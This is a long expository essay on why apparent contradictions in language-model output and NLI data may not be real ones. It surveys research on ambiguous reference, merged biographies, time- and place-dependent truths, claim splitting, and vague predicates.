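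If we always assume that two sentences describe the same event, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because no event is both an appointment and a lunch. If we never assume this, Bowman and colleagues write, contradictions remain only between sentences that make "broad universal assertions". "A boat sank in the Pacific" would still contradict "No boat has ever sunk in the Pacific", but not "A boat sank in the Atlantic".

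Bowman and colleagues assumed that paired statements were about the same event, but they used photo captions, for which this assumption is usually harmless. They showed workers a photo's caption without the photo and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. The original caption and each new one are therefore about the same scene. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that this reduces the problem without removing it. For example, a worker who contradicts "A dog is lying in the grass" has to assume that the photo shows one prominent dog. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) extended the approach to other kinds of text in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They asked for a sentence that was "definitely incorrect about the situation or event" in the original line, so both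 sentences are again about one event.

The labels in SNLI make sense only to someone who knows that the two sentences in a pair are treated as captions of one photo. One pair consists of "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and "A man is driving down a lonely road". All five annotators reasonably labelled it a contradiction. Anyone who found the sentences in two different newspapers would assume they were unrelated.

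The other rule does leave few contradictions. In *PROPSEGMENT* (Chen, Buthpitiya and colleagues, 2022), annotators compared individual claims from one document with a second document on the same topic, and judged for themselves whether the two referred to the same things. Only 0.2% of their labels were contradictions. The share in SNLI is about a third, because workers had to write one false caption for every true one. Uncertain reference explains only part of the low share in *PROPSEGMENT*. The documents also mostly agreed on the facts and differed in focus, because they were news reports of one event or Wikipedia pages on one subject.

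The few contradictions that turned up were mostly about facts that don't change over time. For example, one text said that the San Francisco 49ers joined the National Football League in 1949, when two leagues merged, and another dated the merger to 1950. Neither statement is a broad universal assertion, so Bowman and colleagues overstated the point. Two texts can refer to the same thing by name, provided that readers can tell which bearer of the name is meant. This helps methods that look for contradictions in biographies, which consist largely of fixed facts about named people.

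### Evidence from the wrong page

*On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how NLI programs trained on such data perform when the two sentences may refer to different things. The researchers took claims from two fact-checking datasets, searched Wikipedia for each claim by keyword, and paired it with every sentence in the top ten passages. An NLI model called RoBERTa then labelled each pair. Most passages came from pages about something else, so the right label was normally neutral. But on these pages RoBERTa reported contradictions far more often than entailments, even when the claim was true.

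To find out how many of these contradictions were real, Chen and colleagues drew a random sample from the wrong-page pairs that RoBERTa had labelled as entailment or contradiction. They labelled 1,143 pairs by hand and called the result RefNLI. None of the usual three labels fits a pair whose relation depends on an unclear referent, so they added a fourth label, "ambiguous".

| Label | When it applies | Pairs |
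|---|---|---|
| Neutral | The evidence can't support or contradict the claim, whatever its words refer to. | 905 |
| Ambiguous | The answer depends on what some expression refers to, and the text doesn't settle it. | 135 |
| Contradiction | Both probably concern the same thing, and the evidence makes the claim unlikely. | 66 |
| Entailment | Both probably concern the same thing, and the evidence fully supports the claim. | 37 |

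One ambiguous pair combines the claim that Sabbir Khan debuted as a director in 2001 with a sentence in which "he" debuted in 2009. The two conflict only if "he" is Khan. In a neutral pair, the claim is that Wales has a region rich in coal, and the evidence describes the discovery of rare-earth elements at an unnamed place. Coal isn't a rare-earth element, so it makes no difference whether that place is in Wales. RoBERTa labelled both pairs as contradictions. People can draw these distinctions fairly consistently. When three of the researchers labelled 102 claims separately, their agreement was 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

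Chen and colleagues then trained T5, a language model of moderate size, on combinations of five NLI datasets. They also tested Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a much larger Google model, after giving it eight worked examples.

| Model | Precision for contradictions | Share of the 66 contradictions found |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on SNLI only | 8.4% | 93.9% |
| T5 trained on all five datasets | 15.8% | 92.4% |
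| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 36.8% | 59.1% |

These percentages imply that T5, trained on everything, reported about 387 contradictions, of which 61 were real. Gemini reported about 106, of which 39 were real. The label counts given with the results add up to 1,008, so Chen and colleagues seem to have left out the 135 ambiguous pairs. If a model also labelled some of those pairs as contradictions, its precision on the full set would be even lower.

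But the pairs in RefNLI are hard cases, because each comes from a wrong page and had already led RoBERTa to report a relation that usually wasn't there. The models would probably make far fewer mistakes on ordinary pairs of unrelated sentences, so 16% and 37% are not estimates of how often reported contradictions in general are real. Gemini 1.0 Ultra dates from 2023, and the gap between it and T5 suggests that more capable models handle these cases better.

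Chen and colleagues suspected that T5 had learned the mistake from its training data, so they tried removing the pairs most likely to have caused it. For each training pair labelled entailment or contradiction, they divided the number of words the two sentences share by the number of different words in the two combined. They discarded pairs that scored 0.15 or less, reasoning that sentences with so few words in common probably got their label only because the annotators assumed a shared scene. The sentences about the race car and the lonely road share one word, "a", out of 17, which gives 0.06, so they would discard this pair.

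After the filtering, T5's precision for contradictions rose from 15.8% to 20.3%, while the share of real contradictions it found fell from 92.4% to 84.8%. It made about 220 false reports instead of 326, and missed five more real contradictions. That is a useful gain from such a simple rule, and it supports the idea that the training data contributes to the problem. But the rule can't remove pairs like the two boats, which share six of their eight words and score 0.75. Sentences about two people with the same name also tend to share many words.

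Unclear reference is common even in the datasets designed to control it. Chen and colleagues examined 500 sentence pairs from a relabelled part of SNLI and 500 from a relabelled part of its successor, and found ambiguous references in 47% of the first set and 46% of the second. A hundred people had labelled each pair without being told to assume that both sentences described the same scene, and they tended to label the ambiguous pairs neutral.

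### Several people in one biography

In the examples so far, two statements that seem to contradict each other can both be true because they are about different people, things or events. But a model can also combine true statements about several people into a false account of one person, a problem that Chiang and Lee (2024) studied in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*.

In one study, researchers picked 500 names that each belong to more than one person on Wikipedia, 4.6 people on average. For each name, they gave a language model five Wikipedia passages found by a search and asked for a biography. Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, but a swimmer of that name was born in 1936 and a different Dick Hanley, known for American football, died in 1970. Another biography combines three men named John Hemming. It describes an explorer of the Amazon, but says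 he went to the grammar school that the second man attended and earned the physics degree that belongs to the third.

FActScore, a common way to score such texts, splits them into short factual claims and measures the share that Wikipedia supports. John Hemming's biography scores 100%, because each claim is supported by at least one page. Chiang and Lee propose a stricter score, D-FActScore, which groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one individual, then matches each group to a single person on Wikipedia and checks the claims against that person's page only. If Dick Hanley's biography contained only the two years, its FActScore would be 2/2 but its D-FActScore would be 1/2, whichever Hanley it was matched to.

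Chiang and Lee hired annotators to apply both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models. The annotators also counted how many people a reader could tell apart in each text and how many people its facts were actually about.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader can tell apart | People the facts come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
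| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT usually wrote separate accounts of the different people, while Llama merged them. The version of Llama with 70 billion parameters did hardly any better than the one with 13 billion, scoring 86.4% against 86.0% when all 500 names were scored automatically. These models are from 2023. Chiang and Lee chose the names because they were ambiguous, so the scores provide little evidence about biographies of people with unusual names.

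A merged biography need not contain a contradiction, since someone could have been born in 1936 and died in 1970. But suppose a model gives the swimmer's birth year in its description of Dick Hanley and the football man's birth year when asked again. Whether this is a strict contradiction depends on what determines who "Dick Hanley" refers to. If the source of the information determines it, the two statements are about different men and both are true. If a reader's reasonable understanding of the description determines it, both statements are about the one man it appears to describe, and at least one is false.

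D-FActScore follows the reader's understanding of whom a text describes, which seems right for checking a text. Readers can't see where a model got each fact, so a description that gives one man another man's birth year misinforms them even if every sentence has a true source. On this view, two conflicting birth years still prove that the text contains an error. The text may also include other facts about the wrong man, and deleting the birth year, as Mündler and colleagues' pipeline would, leaves those in place.

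Short answers to questions are different because they don't describe anyone at length. A model that was asked in 2019 how old *Toolbox Murders* was could have answered 15 one time and 41 the next. Each answer is correct for one of the films, and no surrounding text makes either answer false. Chiang and Lee cite an estimate from *AmbigQA* (Min et al., 2020) that about 23% of the questions in its dataset are ambiguous because it is unclear which person or thing they refer to.

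Mündler and colleagues also applied their method to 1,500 short questions. Between 74.2% and 83.8% of the contradictions the method detected were real, depending on the model and whether it could consult retrieved text. They don't say how many of the false detections came from questions with more than one correct answer.

### How well the pipeline fixes the subject

Mündler and colleagues address the problem of reference by comparing two sentences that share a name, a preceding text and a relation, which gives the generator little opportunity to write about a different subject. RefNLI's sentences came from unrelated pages, so they had no such shared context.

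They compared their request with three other ways of getting a second sentence from ChatGPT.

| Request to the generator | Sentences with a contradiction | Precision in detecting contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the description freely | 5.1% | 76.8% |
| Rephrase the original sentence | 0.2% | 33.3% |
| Write questions about the sentence, then answer them | 10.3% | 81.9% |
| Fill the blank in the triple | 17.7% | 84.2% |

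A model asked to rephrase a sentence is given the original answer, so it almost always repeats that answer. When ChatGPT rephrased the sentence about Freeman's birth, it kept the date of August 15, 1955. Mündler and colleagues say that free continuation often yields pairs of sentences about different subjects, which don't contradict each other. Asked for two possible next sentences about Freeman, ChatGPT wrote one about his election to an academy and one about his work on image processing.

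The blank clearly produces more contradictions. A rough calculation suggests that its higher precision is not evidence that it also prevents false contradictions caused by a change of subject. Out of 1,000 sentences, about 177 lead to a real contradiction with the blank and 51 with free continuation. ChatGPT as judge found 83.2% of the real contradictions with the blank. If it finds the same share with free continuation, it correctly reports about 147 contradictions with the blank and 42 with free continuation. It then also makes about 28 false reports with the blank, where its precision is 84.2%, and about 13 with free continuation, where its precision is 76.8%.

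The calculation treats each sentence as one pair, although some sentences have several, and the 83.2% may not apply here. Still, it indicates that precision rose because there were more real contradictions to find, not because the judge made fewer false reports. This is plausible because a generator that starts describing a different person or thing usually changes the topic too. No competent judge would see a conflict between Freeman's election and his research. The pairs that could mislead a judge are those that keep the topic and change only the referent, like the two boats, and the comparison doesn't measure how often the blank produces them.

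### Ambiguities that the request leaves open

If a request is ambiguous, giving it to a language model twice can produce statements about different people, things or events. For example, the model may write about one person the first time and another the second.

Two statements that use the same name can be about different people. Mündler and colleagues took their test subjects from Wikipedia titles, some of which include a clarification, such as "John Holt (author)" and "Corey Parker (actor)". An ordinary user would probably type only "John Holt". The earlier part of the model's description would normally show which John Holt is meant, but the opening sentence has nothing before it. And if the description has already merged two people, the earlier part fits both.

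The surrounding text often shows whom a pronoun refers to. The subject of the triple for Freeman's birth is "He", which must mean Freeman because the preceding sentence mentions no one else. The pronoun is harder to interpret in GPT-4's description of François Richard, an archbishop of Paris. There, Richard takes office on the death of Archbishop Guibert, and "he" becomes a cardinal in 1890, or in 1896 in the response to the second request. Guibert is the last man mentioned before "he", but Guibert was dead by then, so "he" must be Richard both times.

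A description like "the president" can be ambiguous even with all the preceding text. One of the test topics was relations between Brazil and Angola. If two sentences in an article on this topic give different years for a state visit by the president, they may be about the presidents of different countries.

The largest gap concerns events, because the triple specifies a subject and a relation but not an occasion. Llama2-70B-Chat wrote that Ron Ridenhour, the American soldier who helped to expose the My Lai massacre, "was deployed to Vietnam in 1968". On the second request, it gave the year as 1967. Mündler and colleagues list this as a self-contradiction, and ChatGPT removed the date. The man, the relation and the preceding text are the same, but both sentences can be true because soldiers can serve more than one tour. "Was deployed to Vietnam in" is therefore not a functional relation.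 "Was first deployed to Vietnam in" would be one, because a soldier can have only one first deployment there.

Most readers would take the description to mean that Ridenhour went to Vietnam once, and they may well be right. If he did go only once, the two statements strictly contradict each other, but someone would have to check that fact. A judge that can answer only Yes or No cannot report that the contradiction depends on it. RefNLI's "ambiguous" label would let the judge do so. A more specific request could avoid the question. If the generator had to give the year of Ridenhour's first deployment both times, two different years could not both be right.

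## Truths that depend on time, place and context

Two statements about the same person or thing can both be true if they apply to different times, places or standards. The third premise of the argument for the guarantee excludes such pairs because it requires the same time, context and respect. But everyday sentences seldom mention all of these, so a judge has to infer the missing details.

### Fixed meaning and what a sentence says on an occasion

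The sentence "It is raining" has the same meaning in English every day, but someone who says it in Glasgow on Monday makes a different claim from someone who says it in Cairo on Tuesday. The philosopher David Kaplan distinguished an expression's *character*, the meaning that linguistic convention fixes for every occasion, from its *content*, which is what it expresses on a particular occasion.

An *indexical* is an expression with one character whose content varies with the context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* gives "I", "here" and "today" as standard examples. In Kaplan's theory a context includes at least a speaker, a time, a place and a possible world, and the character determines the content once the context is given:

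content = character(context)

If one speaker says "It is raining" about Glasgow at noon on Monday, and another says "It is not raining" about Cairo at noon on Tuesday, both can be right. One sentence is the negation of the other, but the claims are about different places and times, so they don't contradict each other.

The encyclopedia describes a common test for context-sensitivity. A sentence passes if one speaker can say it while another says its negation at the same moment without the two contradicting each other. "I am hungry" passes, and so does "It is raining" if the speakers are in different towns. Philosophers dispute the test. A teacher who says "Every student has a pencil" normally means the students in her class, but Kent Bach and Scott Soames hold that the sentence itself is always about all the students in the universe, and that the teacher uses it to claim something narrower.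 The guarantee that one of two contradictory claims is false doesn't depend on who is right, because both sides can accept that two teachers who use the sentence about different classes make different claims.

Unlike propositions as the argument defines them, Kaplan's contents need not include a time. For Kaplan, the content of "Mary is a philosopher" consists only of Mary and the property of being a philosopher, so it can be false one year and true ten years later. Some theorists do include the time, and take "Fred is hungry", said at time *t*, to mean that Fred is hungry at *t*.

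The table applies the distinction to four expressions that often appear in a language model's answers.

| Expression | What the context supplies | Two statements that can both be true |
|---|---|---|
| currently | a time | "She currently lives in Rome" / "She currently lives in Oslo", two years later |
| the latest version | a product and a time | "The latest version of Python is 3.12", in January 2024 / "The latest version of Python is 3.13", in January 2025 |
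| here | a place and its extent | "There is no airport here", about a village / "There is an airport here", about the county around it |
| legal | a jurisdiction and a time | "It is legal to buy beer at 18", about Britain / "It is not legal to buy beer at 18", about the United States |

"Legal" resembles "ready", which the encyclopedia discusses, though "legal" isn't on the usual lists of indexicals. An act that is legal must be legal somewhere, just as someone who is ready must be ready for something.

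Words like "here" and "now" can refer to a place or time other than the speaker's. *Notes to Indexicals*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the examples of a person who points at a map and says "Next week, I'll be here", and a biographer who writes that George Washington "now needed to get across the Delaware River". A language model is not in any town, so "here" in its answer must refer to a place given by the user's question or the surrounding text. "Currently" is harder to interpret, because the model may be repeating a web page from years ago. Readers can't see that page and will take "currently" to mean the time of the answer. If we judge a text by what a reader would reasonably understand, as seemed right for biographies that merge two people, then a statement with an out-of-date "currently" is false.

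### Updates and revisions

Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, separate two reasons for changing a database record. An *update* brings the record into line with a world that has changed. Their example is an instruction to increase Joe's salary by 5%, where the old figure was true until the raise. A *revision* takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same, as when an accountant finds that someone mistyped Joe's salary, so the recorded figure was never true.

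Updates and revisions also support different conclusions. Suppose we know that exactly one of two lamps in a closed room is on, and then learn that the left lamp is on. If nobody has touched the lamps, this is a revision, and the right lamp must be off. If someone has just gone in to make sure that the left lamp is on, this is an update. For updates, *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) describes applying the change to each possible situation separately. If the left lamp was already on, the right one is off. If the right lamp was on, both are on now. We therefore can't tell whether the right lamp is on. Old and new information can be combined, or treated as contradictory, only if the thing they describe has not changed in between.

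Two conflicting records may not show whether the facts changed or one record was wrong. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* discusses a reasoner who believes that a bird called Tweety doesn't have a broken wing, then gets evidence that it does. The wing may have just broken, or the belief may have been wrong from the start, and the evidence alone doesn't settle which. A judge that sees two undated statements has the same problem.

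Both kinds of change occur in ordinary office records. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on company documents and messages, includes a deadline that moved from 1 September at 20:00 to 2 September at 18:00. This is an update, since the earlier deadline was correct until the change. In another case, a revised memo corrects the number of interviews from 43 to 34, which is a revision if nobody added or removed any interviews. The memo also adds a row with the value 23. When asked for the value in the new row, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the test, answered 34. Even recent models can therefore confuse versions of a record when all the versions remain available.

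A database can avoid the problem by storing the period for which each fact holds. *TOKI* (2026), a design for the long-term memory of AI agents, defines a contradiction between two stored facts in this way. If *s* is the subject, *p* the predicate, *o* the object and *V* the period during which the fact is supposed to hold, two facts contradict each other when

s₁ = s₂, p₁ = p₂, o₁ ≠ o₂ and V₁ ∩ V₂ ≠ ∅

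The last condition means that the two periods share at least one moment. The definition works only for relations in which each subject has at most one object at a time, such as "is married to" in a country without polygamy. For those relations, it states the time condition of premise 3 exactly.

### A mayor who leaves office

Keisha Lance Bottoms was mayor of Atlanta until January 2022, when Andre Dickens succeeded her. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) lists the two mayors as an example of how an answer in a test dataset goes out of date. Suppose a language model names each of them at some point.

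| First statement | Second statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The mayor is Keisha Lance Bottoms", in December 2021 | "The mayor is Andre Dickens", in February 2022 | Both are true. |
| "The mayor is Keisha Lance Bottoms", in 2025, from memory | "The mayor is Andre Dickens", in 2025, from a search result | The first is false. |
| "In 2021 the mayor was Keisha Lance Bottoms", in 2025 | "The mayor is Andre Dickens", in 2025 | Both are true. |

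The conversation in 2025 is easy to misjudge. The model answers the first question from what it learned in training, and in its next turn it answers from a web page that a search engine has found. It is tempting to say that neither answer is false, because the world changed. But the world changed in January 2022, more than three years before either answer. Atlanta had the same mayor during both turns, and both answers say who is mayor in 2025, so they strictly contradict each other. In Katsuno and Mendelzon's terms, the model's stored information needed an update, while a reader who believed the first answer has to make a revision. (Whether the first answer still counts if the model takes it back is a question about withdrawn claims.)

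*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) calls a conflict between documents temporal if every piece of evidence is true at its own time, and misinformation if some piece is wrong. This rule works well for dated documents. A 2017 article that has LeBron James playing for Cleveland and a 2019 article that has him playing for Los Angeles were both correct. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) uses his changes of team to show why such collections of documents are difficult for language models. But if a model repeats the 2017 article today, in the present tense and without a date, it makes a new statement about the present. A judge that applied the rule using the dates of the model's sources would excuse errors that mislead readers.

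The search result isn't always correct, since a search can also return an old page. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), a study of conflicting search results, recommends preferring the most recent information when answers change over time. That is sensible advice, but following it requires knowing the date of each source.

In 2023, a model's answers from memory must often have differed from its answers with search. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) tested models without web access on questions about recent or fast-changing facts, and GPT-4 never got more than 15% of them right. The full test also included stable facts and questions with false premises. Across all of it, search results raised GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6 percentage points, or by 49.0 under a stricter standard that penalised any false or outdated detail. Not all of these changes would be contradictions, because GPT-4 declined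 to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions and a refusal doesn't contradict a later answer.

In Mündler and colleagues' pipeline, one model writes both statements within a short time, so the world is very unlikely to change between them. It therefore matters little that their definition of a self-contradiction doesn't mention time. But a system that compares a new answer with one stored last month has to record when the model gave each answer. When Mündler and colleagues gave retrieved text to both the generator and the judge in their question-answering test, the share of answers with a detected contradiction fell from 18.2% to 12.7% for ChatGPT and from 38.0% to 21.5% for Llama2-70B-Chat. Many of the remaining contradictions arose when the retrieved text was irrelevant or lacked the answer.

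### Standards that a sentence leaves out

Suppose Susan is both a professional philosopher and a professional basketball player. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show that "Susan is tall" and "Susan is not tall" can both be true on the same day, if the first compares her with philosophers and the second with basketball players. Some theorists think that the sentence contains an unpronounced phrase such as "for a philosopher". Others think that the speaker supplies the comparison without any such phrase. Either way, a judge needs to know what the comparison is. (Matters of taste may depend on a person's standard in a similar way, but they raise further problems.)

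Counting provides a similar example. ChatGPT wrote about the PlayStation 4, "Released in 2013, it is the eighth generation of consoles in the PlayStation series." When asked to fill in a blank, it wrote, "It is the fourth generation of the PlayStation console series." Mündler and colleagues rightly present this as a self-contradiction, because both sentences give the console's generation within the PlayStation series. The PlayStation 4 is the fourth of Sony's main home consoles, so the first sentence is false.

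Both statements would have been true if ChatGPT had written only "it is an eighth-generation console". Historians of video games also group the consoles of all manufacturers into generations, and the PlayStation 4 belongs to the eighth, along with Microsoft's Xbox One. ChatGPT may well have mixed up this count with the count of PlayStation consoles, which would explain the number eight. But a judge should still treat the sentence as false, because the words "in the PlayStation series" specify which count applies. The pipeline's revision removed the falsehood by keeping only the year of release.

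Laws and release dates can vary by country in the same way. One of Vu and colleagues' questions is whether Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* has entered the public domain in the United States, which it did in 2023. In Britain, copyright normally lasts for 70 years after the author's death, and Woolf died in 1941. So in 2015, "*To the Lighthouse* is in the public domain" was true in Britain, and its negation was true in the United States. Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026), in *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, found that Wikidata, a public database of facts, gives six release dates for the film *Chariots of Fire*, from 30 March 1981 to 7 May 1982, depending on the country. "Was released on" is therefore a functional relation only when the country is specified.

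Measurements depend on conventions too. Wei and colleagues report that a Wikipedia table gives the elevation of Dakar as 22 metres and Wikidata gives 10 metres. They label this a direct conflict, their category for values that extra detail can't reconcile. But they say the figures may come from different places in the city, in which case specifying the places would reconcile them. A judge shouldn't conclude that one of the figures is false without information about where each was measured.

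### Truth within a story

Mündler and colleagues included the cartoon character Homer Simpson among their test topics. "Homer Simpson works at a nuclear power plant" is true in the usual sense, even though Homer is fictional. David Lewis argued in 1978 that such a sentence is short for one that begins "In such-and-such a story". Let F stand for "in *The Simpsons*" and *p* for "Homer works at a power plant". The ordinary claim about Homer is then F(*p*), which is compatible with ¬*p*, the claim that nobody called Homer Simpson really works there in the way the series shows. The strict contradictory of F(*p*) is ¬F(*p*), the claim that the series does not show him working there.

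A story can also be inconsistent. A 1991 episode of The Simpsons shows Homer at high school in 1974, while a 2008 episode shows him as a young man in the 1990s. A model that gives two birth years for Homer may have reported each episode correctly, and the two statements don't conflict if the model says which episode each year is based on. Without that context, a reader would probably be misled into taking both years to describe one consistent life. A judge therefore can't assume that a fictional character has only one birth year, as a real person does.

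### How many questions depend on time or place

In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) tried to measure how often the answer to a question depends on when or where someone asks it. They took questions from four English datasets that researchers already used to test question-answering programs, and asked annotators whether each answer depended on time or place. Annotators could answer yes, maybe or no, and a question counted as dependent if at least two of them said it did. About 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches, had answers that depended on time or place. In every dataset they examined, at least 10% of the questions had answers that depended on time.

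The percentages in the finished *SituatedQA* collection are much higher, between 28% and 46%, but they don't measure how common such questions are, because Zhang and Choi added more questions of a kind that often depends on time and created place-dependent questions by deleting place names. They had to create the place-dependent questions because annotators of earlier datasets had often rejected questions that depended on an unstated place, so figures from those datasets probably understate how often place matters.

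Two correct answers can look contradictory when the question depends on where the asker lives. Asked which COVID-19 vaccine "our government" authorised first, a program should tell a South Korean AstraZeneca and an American Pfizer. Zhang and Choi tested which country programs assume when a question doesn't name one. A program that searched Wikipedia gave the correct answer for the United States 23.8% of the time, for India 10.0% and for rarely mentioned places 2.9%. There were only 42 American questions and 20 Indian ones, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a preference for the United States is plausible given what such programs are trained on.

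Users of chatbots may ask about changing facts even more often. Pletenev and colleagues collected real questions put to an AI chat assistant, and trained linguists marked each as *evergreen*, if its answer stays the same, or *mutable*, if it changes. Most were mutable, so the researchers added 1,449 artificial evergreen questions to balance the set. This brought the total to 4,757, which suggests that roughly 3,300 were real. But the real questions came from internal testing of one assistant, and its testers may not have asked what the public asks. Vu and colleagues' test gives no estimate of how often users ask about changing facts, because they chose equal numbers of never-changing, slow-changing, fast-changing and false-premise questions.

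These figures don't measure how often false contradictions occur. A question whose answer can change over time causes one only if two answers apply to different times and the judge fails to notice. But for many answers, premise 3 depends on information that the words alone don't give.

Models can often recognise mutable questions when asked. Pletenev and colleagues gave twelve models ten worked examples and asked whether each question was evergreen. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.64, the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 0.875 across seven languages, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.807. A small program that they trained for the task scored 0.906. A model's uncertainty when answering a question correlated only weakly (0.17 to 0.35) with whether the answer changes over time. A contradiction detector would therefore do better to classify the question explicitly, and to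 ask for dates when it is mutable, than to rely on the answering model's uncertainty.

### What short claims leave out

Many fact-checking programs, including FActScore, split a text into short claims before checking it. This makes errors easier to locate, but careless splitting can remove the words that made two statements compatible.

| What is lost | What the text says | Claims that now seem to conflict |
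|---|---|---|
| A date | "In 2019 entry cost £5. In 2024 it cost £8." | "Entry cost £5." / "Entry cost £8." |
| A condition | "The museum opens on Mondays in summer but not in winter." | "The museum opens on Mondays." / "The museum does not open on Mondays." |
| The referent of a pronoun | "The museum opened in 1931. Its rival is younger: it opened in 1950." | "The museum opened in 1931." / "It opened in 1950." |

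All three conflicts come from splitting the text into short claims, so everything in the original can be true. A judge that sees only those claims can't tell these conflicts from real ones.

The usual remedy is *decontextualization*, rewriting each claim so that it makes sense on its own. "It opened in 1950" becomes "The museum's rival opened in 1950". *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) points out that the rewrite can also add too much. The claim "The museum's rival, a privately owned gallery with 300 paintings, opened in 1950" may be false because of the number of paintings even though the date is right. A contradiction could likewise concern the added detail rather than the original claim. Gunjal and Durrett therefore propose that a claim should stand alone with as little extra information as possible, and they call such claims molecular facts. In their experiments, this approach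 balanced adding little with checking facts accurately when the original was ambiguous.

Some programs rely on an instruction to the model. *SciClaims* (2025), a system for checking biomedical claims, prompts the model to make each claim understandable without the passage it came from and to leave out "narrative context". These instructions may conflict, since a sentence such as "In the 2019 trial, the patients were all over 65" looks like narrative context but may be a condition on the result.

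*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) introduces Claimify, a program that extracts factual claims from text. It identifies a passage as ambiguous when the passage has several plausible readings and the context doesn't show which is right. In a comparison with other methods, 99% of Claimify's claims followed from the source text, which only one other method matched. That figure doesn't show that the claims kept their context, because "It opened in 1950" follows from the museum text when "it" is read correctly. A separate, more relevant test checked whether missing context would change a fact-checker's verdict, and Claimify was the least likely of the methods to leave out such context. This is good evidence that it would also cause fewer false contradictions, although the test didn't measure those directly.

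A questioner can also put the context in the question. Zhang and Choi appended phrases such as "as of 2017" or "in Tokyo" to their questions. For the program that searched Wikipedia, adding the place raised accuracy on place-dependent questions from 6.1% to 25.0%. Adding the date to time-dependent questions lowered accuracy slightly, from 19.4% to 18.6%, and accuracy rose to 23.0% only after further training on dated examples. Without that training, another 7.8% of the answers to the dated questions were correct for a different date in the data. These programs are from 2021, and current models probably follow such phrases better. Even if a model ignores the date, stating it helps a judge, because two different answers to "Who was mayor of Atlanta in March 2025?" can't both be true, as they might be if the question were only "Who is the mayor?"

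## Vague predicates and matters of taste

When a predicate has no definite boundary, two statements can contradict each other about the same subject, time and place and still leave it unclear whether either is false. For example, ChatGPT introduced William T. Freeman as a renowned researcher. If it had said in a second response that he was not renowned, a reader who knew all his prizes and publications might still be unable to tell which statement was false.

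A word is *vague* if it has borderline cases, which are things it neither clearly applies to nor clearly fails to apply to. "Famous", "large", "early" and "successful" are vague words common in encyclopedia-style text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* separates borderline cases that more information would settle from those that no inquiry could settle. A mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index, but some boys will be borderline on any test. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts "Mary has 11 siblings", which anyone can check by counting, with "Mary has many siblings", which may still be unclear after counting.

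"Large" and "early" each depend on a single scale. "Successful" depends on several, such as a film's ticket sales, reviews and prizes, so speakers can disagree about how much each one matters and where to draw the line.

Vague words lead to the *sorites* paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Eubulides of Miletus stated it about grains of wheat in the fourth century BCE. This version is about towns:

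1. A town of 100,000 people is large.
2. If a town of *n* people is large, so is a town of *n* − 1 people.
3. Therefore, a town of one person is large.

The conclusion follows after 99,999 uses of the second line. It is plainly false and the first line is plainly true, so the second line must be at fault. But in standard logic, denying the second line means that at some point a single resident makes the difference between a large town and one that isn't. Theories of vagueness differ mainly in how they deal with this, but also on whether one of two conflicting statements about a borderline case must be false.

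### Four answers about a town of 65,000 people

Suppose a model is asked twice about an English town of 65,000 people, and writes "The town is large" the first time and "The town is not large" the second. Suppose also that reasonable speakers could set the minimum population for a large English town only at 50,000, 60,000 or 70,000. These figures are invented, modelled on an example about tall men in Alxatib and Pelletier's *The Psychology of Vagueness* (2011).

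On the *epistemic* view, which the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends, exactly one line is correct and nobody can find out which. If it is 60,000, "The town is not large" is false. If it is 70,000, "The town is large" is false. Either way the guarantee holds and exactly one of the statements is false, whereas two conflicting birth years may both be wrong. But no one could tell from a reference work which statement to correct. Many philosophers also doubt that there is a hidden fact about exactly how many people make a town large.

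*Supervaluationists*, following Kit Fine (1975), consider every acceptable way of making a vague word precise. They count a statement as true if it is true on all of these sharpenings and false if it is false on all of them.

| Cut-off | "Large" | "Not large" | "Large and not large" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | true | false | false |
| 60,000 | true | false | false |
| 70,000 | false | true | false |

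"The town is large and not large" is false on every sharpening, so it is false. But "The town is large" is true on two of the three sharpenings and false on the third, so it is neither true nor false, and the same goes for "The town is not large". On each sharpening one of these two statements is false, but neither is false on all three. The contradiction between them therefore proves only that at least one is not true, as in Strawson's account of the king of France.

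A failed presupposition is still a mistake, but calling a borderline town large is less obviously one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that someone who learns that a case is borderline should withdraw the plain assertion and hedge. If that is right, the model claimed more than it had grounds for, even though it wrote nothing false.

*Three-valued* theories add a value of ½ for borderline cases to the usual 1 for true and 0 for false. Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, gives the rules for "not" and "and", in which *v* is the value of a statement:

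v(¬A) = 1 − v(A)

v(A ∧ B) = min(v(A), v(B))

If "The town is large" has the value ½, then so do its negation and the conjunction of the two. In Strong Kleene logic, ½ means "neither true nor false", so none of the three is false. Supervaluationism, by contrast, counts the conjunction as false. Fine found the Strong Kleene result unacceptable, writing in a sentence that Ripley quotes, "Surely P ∧ ¬P is false even though P is indefinite".

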